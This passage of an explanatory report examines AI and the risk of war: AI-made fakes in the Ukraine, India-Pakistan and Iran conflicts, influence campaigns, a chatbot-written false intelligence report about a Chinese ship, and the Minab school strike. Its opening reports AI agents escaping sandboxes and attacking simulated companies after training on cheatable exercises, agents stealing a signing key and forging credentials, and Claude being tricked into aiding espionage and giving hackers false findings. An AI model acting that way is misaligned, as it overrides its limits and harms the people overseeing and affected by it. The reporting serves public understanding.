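The most direct way to settle the Hugging Face case would be to run the same experiment on the model behind most of the attack. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers. Other evidence could still help. If the problem is mainly the test set-up, the behaviour should disappear when environments are sealed, tasks are solvable and limits are clear, and it should hardly ever appear in ordinary use. Finding it in everyday office work, with the safeguards on and the limits spelled out, would point to loss of control, as would finding agents that hid their actions from people rather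 than from a scorer. Most of the records that could answer these questions belong to the companies.

Training may matter more than the test environment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other simulated companies, while models without that training did nothing as severe. It is encouraging that developers can repair such exercises, but they have been trying to for years. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

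### Agents that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent to try to break into the networks of about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for example to approve the theft of data.

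The hackers got Claude's help by falsely telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude also misled the hackers, presumably unintentionally, by sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. A spy agency that passed such findings to its government without checking them could misinform its own leaders. Anthropic's percentages are hard to verify because the company released little of the technical evidence that other security teams would need.

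In August 2025 Anthropic had reported an earlier, criminal case, in which one person used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Claude helped decide what to take and wrote the ransom demands. Both cases are evidence only about AI-assisted operations, and they show how few people are now needed to run one. OpenAI expects attackers to start using large groups of cooperating agents like those that entered Hugging Face.

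### Signatures, and the December statement

An intruder who wants to start a war with a false order has to get someone to believe it. On many networks, the recipient's computer checks a digital signature, a number that only the real sender should be able to produce. The sender creates the signature with a private key, which is secret, and anyone can check it with the sender's public key.

RSA, a widely used system, can be shown with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and software has reduced the message to the number 4. The sender raises 4 to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

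4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. The recipient raises it to the power of 3, from the public key, and again divides by 33:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message to 5, the check would fail. To forge a new signature, an attacker would need the private key, which they could calculate by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 33. Finding 3 and 11 takes a moment, but the number in RSA-2048 has 617 digits, and there is no publicly known way to factor it with today's computers.

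A mathematical weakness in a digital signature system could therefore be more dangerous than a good imitation of a general's voice, because a forged order would pass even a careful officer's checks.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

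According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses would let someone forge a signature or only read secret messages. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to the new standards, which suggests some of those networks still rely on older ones.

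An attacker who steals a private key can forge signatures without breaking the cryptography. In July, OpenAI's agents stole a key that the package store used to sign login credentials, and forged administrator credentials that the store accepted as genuine. Even strong cryptography can't establish whether a signed message is true. It also can't authenticate a leaked video or an anonymous tip, like the one in Musk's story, because the recipient has no trusted key to check it against.

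## AI-made fakes in recent wars and crises

Digital signatures can protect orders on official networks, but most pictures and videos that people share during a war carry no signature that anyone checks. Since 2022, AI has produced more and more of this material. People usually made or spread the fakes described here, so these fakes are mainly evidence about AI-assisted deception. Some chatbots also wrongly confirmed or denied that footage was authentic, which is AI error. None of these cases shows any sign that an AI system spread falsehoods about a war for its own ends.

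### Ukraine and the Pentagon

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker to display a false message from President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. A deepfake video of him delivering a similar message appeared the same day. The *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, reported that a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram shared the video two hours after the file was created. Users then spread it on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

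Zelensky quickly filmed a reply that called the messages a childish provocation. A researcher told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". Ukraine's government had also warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. There is no sign that any Ukrainian unit obeyed the deepfake. Some Russian commenters thought it was real and guessed that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind.

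On 22 May 2023, a picture on Twitter seemed to show black smoke rising near the Pentagon. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, reported that a verified account posted it at about 8:42 a.m. The picture did little harm until after the stock market opened. According to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, a large financial news account repeated the claim at 10:06, and American shares had fallen by 0.26% by 10:10. Shares soon recovered.

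NPR's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reported that one of the accounts spreading the picture was posing as Bloomberg News, with a blue check mark, which anyone could buy by then. The Russian state broadcaster RT also shared the claim. The local fire department and the Pentagon's police denied any explosion. An investigator pointed out that the fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted photographs of the scene. An Associated Press report in the Dumas Clarion quoted a market analyst who blamed automated trading for much of the market's fall.

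The false tweet about the White House in 2013 lowered share prices by about 1%. It had no picture but came from a trusted news agency's real account. Two cases can't prove much, but the difference between them suggests that a believable source can matter more than a realistic image.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and launched missile strikes on 7 May, and the two nuclear powers fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter. Only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and vote on. The table combines one example from that paper with four from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British research group.

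| Post on X | AI-made? | Views | Correction by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins | Yes | 9.6 million | None |
| Plane crash in Philadelphia, presented as an Indian attack on Karachi's port | No | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Video game clip in a montage from a Pakistani government account | No | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Written claim that the whole port was "in ashes" | No | 2 million | None |
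| Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets | Yes | 0.8 million | None |

The last fake had the fewest views of the five but may have been the most successful, because journalists believed it. Its maker added a new, probably AI-generated soundtrack to video of a real press conference from December 2024. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* found that The Times of India, The Statesman and other Indian outlets reported the admission as fact, then removed or rewrote their stories. The fake also reached prime-time television debates, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*.

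The false story that India had attacked Karachi's port spread at least as widely without AI. At least ten Indian news channels repeated it. The port's own social media account then announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port later blamed the post on a hacker. An Indian government minister shared a false report of the attack, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, fell for a fake newspaper front page that seems to have been made with AI. On 15 May he told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check's *Fact-Check* found that the newspaper had published no such article. The fake page misspelled the force's name as "Aur Force". The battle Dar was boasting about had ended five days earlier, so his mistake could not have affected it, but it shows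 that a senior minister with a ministry to advise him could miss an obvious fake.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Wan (2026) argues that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one. India's chief of defence staff said that his forces had spent 15% of their time countering fake news. In June 2025, a SIPRI researcher had warned that disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related sites together "risked" a nuclear crisis. ThePrint's headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, made the crisis sound much closer than that. By contrast, a February analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Indian and Pakistani leaders had "rather adeptly managed and contained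 escalation".

Wan does not point to any decision that a fake changed. In most of the false stories, the audience's own side was winning, and commanders had better ways to check whether that was true. India's navy knew whether it had attacked Karachi, and Pakistani officials could inspect the port. The fakes were more likely to affect leaders through public opinion. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) describes AI's growing role in spreading hatred and inciting violence. A public that believes it is winning may demand more war, but it may also accept a ceasefire more easily because its leaders can claim victory. Nobody has shown which effect was stronger in May 2025.

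### Iran in 2025 and 2026

According to the European Digital Media Observatory's *The First AI War*, fact-checkers at first found none of the usual old footage they had expected after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Iranians were posting so many real pictures of the damage that there was no shortage for fakes to fill, and some people wrongly dismissed the real pictures as fake. AI-made scenes of destruction in Israel appeared soon after Iran struck back.

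The three most viewed fakes identified in BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* had more than 100 million views between them. Many of the fakes it found showed wrecked Israeli F-35 fighters. If they had all been real, one analyst said, Israel would have lost 15% of its F-35s. Iranian state media shared an AI-made picture of a wrecked F-35, and a clip of one falling, with 21 million views, came from a flight simulator. Israel's armed forces posted old footage of missile barrages.

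The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought far more AI-made fakes. Within about a week, BBC Verify had found AI-made videos and satellite pictures with hundreds of millions of views in total. One of the videos, which showed missiles hitting Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a satellite picture of heavy damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. Iran had struck the base, but the picture was an altered version of one from a year earlier. Three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both.

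Many of these fakes came from people trying to make money. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI-made war videos wanted the payments X makes for popular posts. One expert estimated the rate at $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 20 million such views would earn about $200, enough to reward someone who can make a video in minutes. X said it would suspend payments to people who posted these videos without a label.

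In early March, fake videos that reached the American president appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after an Iranian missile strike. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) found that one video had been online since the 2025 war and that the ship in the other did not match the real carrier. The US military denied the story on 1 March.

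Donald Trump later said that he had seen footage of the carrier burning and called a general to ask about it. The general told him, "Not a bullet was ever fired at it, sir", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). Only Trump has described the call, and it is unclear when he made it or which video he had seen. If he remembered it correctly, a wartime president with nuclear weapons took a fake seriously enough to ask whether he had lost a ship, but he asked before doing anything else, and the general knew the answer.

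### Fakes aimed at officials

A fake made for one official is closer to Musk's scenario than a video made for the public. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister until earlier that month. The caller asked about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff found this out of character and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

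The image and voice seem to have been convincing enough. The impostor failed because the questions were strange, and a better-prepared one might have lasted longer. Even then, the impostor would probably have gained only an embarrassing recording or a hint about American policy, since a senator cannot order a missile launch.

The person who cloned Marco Rubio's voice in June 2025 tried a similar approach. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. A month earlier, the FBI had warned about text messages and AI voice messages impersonating senior American officials. Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, a security company's web page, says the senders tried to build a rapport with their targets before getting into their personal accounts. A stolen account could be more useful than a cloned voice, because the next message would come from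 the official's real address.

The clearest new cases in 2026 were about money. In October, Mexican police arrested the former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, along with members of his family and a bodyguard. Prosecutors accuse them of using AI voice clones to extort large sums from judges, governors and employees of the presidency (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes another scheme, in which a fake prime minister of Singapore on a Zoom call helped cheat a man out of $3.8 million.

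There is no public record of an AI impersonation leading an official to take military action. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 went further than any of these cases, and the caller used his own voice. But the public record is incomplete, since an official who realised too late that he had confided in an impostor would have good reason to keep quiet, and an impostor who wanted only information might never be discovered.

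### How many people influence campaigns reach

Influence campaigns, in which a government or company uses false identities to push its views, work more slowly than a single hoax. AI makes them cheaper to run, but the companies that have caught them mostly report small audiences. In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that ran websites posing as American news outlets. OpenAI found that most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments.

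Anthropic described a more automated campaign in April 2025. A commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 false accounts for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share, but people had chosen the clients' political aims. The campaign was a modest version of the "swarms" that Schroeder and colleagues warned about. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

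In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X, which people linked to RT had created with AI software. The department did not show that the network had changed many people's views.

Tuquero (2026) reported that during the 2026 war, researchers at Clemson University linked about 60 accounts to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The accounts' operators posed as Latina women in Texas or as people in Britain. They posted about immigration or Scottish independence until the war began, then switched to supporting Iran. Meta, which owns Instagram, announced in March that it had removed another Iranian network, with 294 Instagram accounts. Meta had not yet seen any new campaigns about the war, though such campaigns take time to build.

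Views can run much higher than these disclosures suggest. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* counted more than 105 million TikTok views for one pro-Iranian campaign that used AI-made videos, which was 72% of the campaign's total views. Cyabra sells tools for finding such campaigns, so it benefits when they look large, and a view may mean only that a video appeared on someone's screen. The AI developers have the opposite interest, because they would like their products to look harmless, and they can't count campaigns they haven't caught.

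### Asking a chatbot whether footage is real

In all three wars, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, whether footage was real. It called some fake footage real and some real footage fake. In June 2025 it repeatedly called an AI-made video of endless missile trucks real, citing Newsweek and Reuters, although rocks in the video moved by themselves. In 2026 it also called fake videos of Tel Aviv real.

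Grok also rejected real evidence. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes how Grok continued for hours to label a genuine image from the 2026 war as old, and called news reports about it a hoax. ISD found that during the fighting between India and Pakistan, Grok sometimes did not verify claims until days after they appeared.

In the first hours of a battle, a chatbot may find no reliable reports, and false posts may be the only new material available. The resulting errors reached ordinary users. There is no evidence that a government relied on them, but they weaken one of the main ways people now check whether a claim is true.

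### The case that fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that AI would change much less than people feared. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, so adding more would not make people read more. Most people in the democracies they discussed saw few such stories, and those who saw many tended to seek them out because the stories suited their views.

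They also doubted that realistic fakes would be much more effective, because a false caption on an old photograph already works and people have had software for altering pictures for decades. They expected little gain from using AI to tailor messages to each reader. Hackenburg's large 2025 experiment, in which personal details added little to persuasion, supports this view, though Salvi's smaller study of debates with GPT-4 gave a less clear result.

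In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay found that AI did not have the dramatic effect on recent elections that many had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The evidence from wars supports much of this. Khan and colleagues found that recycled images were the most common kind of misinformation on both the Indian and the Pakistani side. The British charity Full Fact similarly concluded in 2026 that much of the false material about Iran was older footage with a new description, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. One of the videos of the burning carrier was also old.

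Unlike old footage, AI can produce evidence for a specific lie the day it is needed, such as the clip of Pakistan's spokesman admitting the loss of two jets in a battle that had only just begun. AI has also become a bigger part of the problem since 2023. The most popular fakes in the recent wars, including the ruined stadium, were often made with it.

War can also increase demand for fakes. During the fighting, a popular Indian account told its followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." As sceptics point out, people who think this way don't need a fake to be convincing, but they will spread many unconvincing ones.

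### A few people for a few hours

The sceptics' evidence covers large populations over weeks or months, but a crisis may depend on what a few people believe for a few hours. A commentary in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers break into a military video call and replace the commander with a deepfake that gives orders. Such a fake would need to fool only one or two officers, and public ridicule later would not undo an order they had already carried out.

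This is a good reason not to take reassurance about war from low engagement figures. But fooling a few decision-makers isn't necessarily easy. Trump could phone a general, Cardin's staff could contact the State Department, and Zelensky could film himself within hours. Each of these checks needed a working phone or internet connection and someone at the other end who knew the truth. An attacker who also cut communications, or struck when the commander was out of reach, would have a much better chance. No known AI fake was combined with either tactic, although the hackers who targeted Ukraine in 2022 did combine a deepfake with a hack of a television channel.

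In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned a conference in Honolulu about a slower danger. He said simple AI tools were destroying leaders' confidence in digital information, which would make it harder for the United States to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter or resist an attack. He added that his staff had played deepfake pranks that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted. The headline of Defense One's article, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, goes further than the words the article quotes from him. But the inference is reasonable, because an enemy may be more willing to attack if it thinks Americans and their allies will be too busy arguing about what happened to respond.

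Bradley offered no measurements, and his command would benefit from more money for countering such threats. But the 2026 war did produce examples of the distrust he described. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-made picture of a bloodstained schoolbag to illustrate a real strike on a girls' school in Minab. An expert told Tuquero that exposing the fake had given "ammunition" to people who denied the bombing. Some people also dismissed a genuine photograph of the victims' burial site as AI-made.

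President Trump called AI Iran's "disinformation weapon" and, as Cai (2026) reported, accused Western news organisations of coordinating with Iran, without giving evidence. He also said that the explosive boats in Iranian footage did not exist. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper, Reuters found real footage from the Iraqi port of Basra of such a boat attacking an oil tanker, with people killed. Trump had correctly learned that the burning carrier was fake, but he seems to have dismissed a real weapon as fake too. In a crisis, that mistake could leave ships unprepared for an attack or lead a government to ignore a genuine warning.

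The United States has become less able to track foreign deception. The Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a State Department centre that did similar work. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that "we are largely flying blind".

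## Machine errors that reached military commanders

AI errors within a military can mislead it even when nobody intends to deceive it. In the most serious case made public, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026. Machines had misled commanders decades earlier with false missile warnings, which are still the best evidence of what stops such errors in time.

### The Chinese ship

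Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, months after it happened, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs American special forces in that region, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence the analyst had on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

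The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

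The report circulated within the military during a war with Iran, and commanders started planning to intercept the ship. All four of CNN's sources described these plans. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

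Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

None of these accounts explains why the officials took a second look. If someone always traces the intelligence to its source before a boarding, the military's normal procedure worked, though very late. If they looked again only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might not be caught.

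CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused one piece of equipment with another or made the whole thing up.

Many outlets ran the story within days, but they were repeating CNN, so they add no evidence beyond its four anonymous sources. At least one repeated it inaccurately. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error, but in CNN's account the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error.

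CNN's sources also said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that pressure to work faster could make analysts more likely to accept a chatbot's conclusions without checking them. The sources gave no figures. Schuler reported that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

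### Washington and Beijing respond

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. A few days after the story appeared, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted the investigators to look for other serious, undisclosed AI targeting failures. They wrote that no intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, least of all one that could be "the impetus for a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary".

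In their letter, the senators were asking whether CNN was right. They cite only "public reports" and refer to a "potential" AI hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that a model makes up. The letter therefore doesn't confirm the story, even though Warner, who signed it, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, gathered reactions but quoted no government official. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, which he thought they could do without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against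 several sources. The article's tone was mild for a story about American troops preparing to board a Chinese ship, perhaps partly because China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington four days later.

### From a boarding to a war

The source who told CNN that the report "almost started a war" was claiming both that the boarding nearly happened and that it would have led to war. All four sources support the first claim to some degree, but the second is one unnamed person's prediction.

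An incident in 1993 gives some reason to doubt the prediction. That July, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, which was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China demanded an apology and the United States refused. The false intelligence led to a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting.

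A much worse mistake in May 1999 also did not lead to war. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA confused it with a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of a more recent boarding by American special forces, in the Indian Ocean in late 2025. They seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme, then let the ship go.

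The 2026 plan was still risky. Armed men would have climbed onto a Chinese ship during a war, and someone might have started shooting. China is also far stronger than it was in the 1990s, and its leaders might feel more pressure to retaliate. But several more things would have had to go wrong before the two governments went to war, and they would probably have had days to talk. A boarding is not a sign that missiles are about to land, so it would not by itself lead either side to strike first. The Maritime Executive judged that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which fits the evidence better than "almost started a war".

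### Three earlier false alarms

Three famous false alarms involved nuclear missiles, so an error would have had far worse consequences. None involved a language model. The table compares them with the case of the ship.

| | What the machines indicated | What was really there | What people checked | Why they held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | A training scenario running on the live warning computers | Data direct from satellites and radars | The sensors had detected no missiles |
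| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five missiles launched from the United States | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | Ground radar, and whether the attack made sense | Five missiles were too few for a first strike, and radar showed nothing |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A missile rising off Norway, possibly from an American submarine | A Norwegian rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights | The rocket's path | It was not heading for Russia |
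| United States, spring 2026 | Nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship | Some other cargo, never made public | Where the intelligence report came from | A chatbot had misidentified the cargo |

In 1979, screens at several American command centres showed the same false attack at once. All the screens were displaying data from the same computers, though the match could have looked like independent confirmation. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers established within about six minutes that there was no attack by checking the sensors directly.

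Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had less information. The satellites were his main source, and radar would take minutes to detect real missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could be certain, and later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Relations with the United States were terrible because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be too strong, because his job was to report what the system detected. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to launch.

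In 1995 a Russian radar crew correctly detected a rocket but didn't know what it was. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message never reached the crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists think accounts of the incident exaggerate the danger. Russia and the United States were on good terms, so Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

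The officers in these cases could spot an error more easily than anyone reading an AI-written report. A satellite warning gives only numbers and places, and Petrov could see that the attack it described made little military sense. A chatbot also supplies reasons for its claim. A story about nuclear parts on a ship in the region was plausible during a war that was partly about Iran's nuclear programme.

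The three cases, which all ended well, are also a biased sample, because if a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, few people would have survived to record it. The cases show how people can stop an error in time, but we can't use them to estimate how often people will.

### What stands between a false report and an attack

The most powerful protection is a second source that would not make the same mistake as the first. Suppose two warning systems each detect 95% of real attacks and each give a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. These figures are invented for the arithmetic. A leader who starts out thinking the chance of an attack is one in a thousand should then revise that estimate as follows:

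- One system gives a warning and there is no other: about 9%
- Both systems give a warning: about 90%
- One gives a warning and the other does not: about 0.5%

This works only if the systems fail independently. If both draw on the same faulty data, as the screens did in 1979, the second warning adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 9%.

Checking a warning against a second system also works less well in a crisis. A leader who already puts the chance of an attack at 5% should raise it to about 83% after one warning. If the second system detects no attack, the estimate should fall only to about 20%, which is the threshold for striking first in the earlier example.

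The chatbot in the ship case may have undermined this protection in a new way. Intelligence officers value a finding more when two kinds of source support it, and this report drew on both public data and intercepted messages. But the chatbot had combined them, so a reader could easily have mistaken one machine's error for agreement between two sources. Someone needed to read the manifest and the intercepts. Asking a second chatbot would have been a poor test, because models trained on similar text can make similar errors.

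Another check is that a warning normally passes through several people, each of whom can question it, before it reaches anyone who can order an attack. In the ship case, though, this chain at first spread the error, because each officer who passed on the report made it look more official. The chain is also weak at the top, because an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval.

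Hotlines let rival governments question each other and explain their actions directly. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, in case Soviet commanders thought they were joining the war. A hotline doesn't help if the other side refuses to talk, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

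All these checks take time. The team planning to board the Chinese ship had hours, and perhaps longer, but a crew facing a missile would have seconds. In December 2024, after months of Houthi missile attacks on ships in the Red Sea, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook returning American jets for missiles, shot one down and fired at another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The navy has not presented this as an AI error, but it illustrates how a trained crew with working radios can fail when it believes it has so little time to respond.

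### Trusting the machine

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, could defeat any check that depends on human judgement. In a 2023 study of this bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

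The specialists had the X-ray in front of them and could have ignored the suggestion, so this is strong evidence that a machine's wrong answer can lead trained people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Experience reduced the effect considerably, which matters if junior analysts are the heaviest users of chatbots. But reading a mammogram is not much like deciding to attack, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* tended to distrust their targeting system.

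In the ship case, automation bias can explain at most the analyst's mistake, because the commanders who ordered the preparations apparently didn't know a machine had written the report. They were trusting a colleague, which is normal and usually sensible. With a label such as "AI identified this cargo and nobody has confirmed it", they would at least have known what they were relying on.

### The school at Minab

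On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Unlike with the false report about the ship, nobody caught this error in time. American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. How much AI contributed is still disputed.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, attributes the error mainly to old databases. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates,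 and its replacement is years behind schedule.

The senators' letter gives AI a larger role, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI.

The military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir with Anthropic's Claude built into it, and neither company has accepted blame. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon, which has the records that could settle the matter, had not released its findings by late November.

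These accounts can all be partly true. If the database listed a school as a naval facility, an AI system or a human planner using it could recommend bombing the school without inventing anything. Something similar happened in Belgrade in 1999, long before such AI systems existed. The case for blaming AI is mostly about speed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once and some of the planning may have been done earlier, but a longer target list still leaves planners less time for each target.

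A separate step, target vetting, is meant to check the intelligence behind each target. It is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Unlike the senators, some targeting experts think more AI would help, because software could compare each target with a public map and flag a school for a person to review.

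The strike did not start the war, which had already begun that day, but it shows that an error can pass every check before an attack. In a confrontation short of war, the same mistake could give the other side a reason to fight.

### Overload and speed

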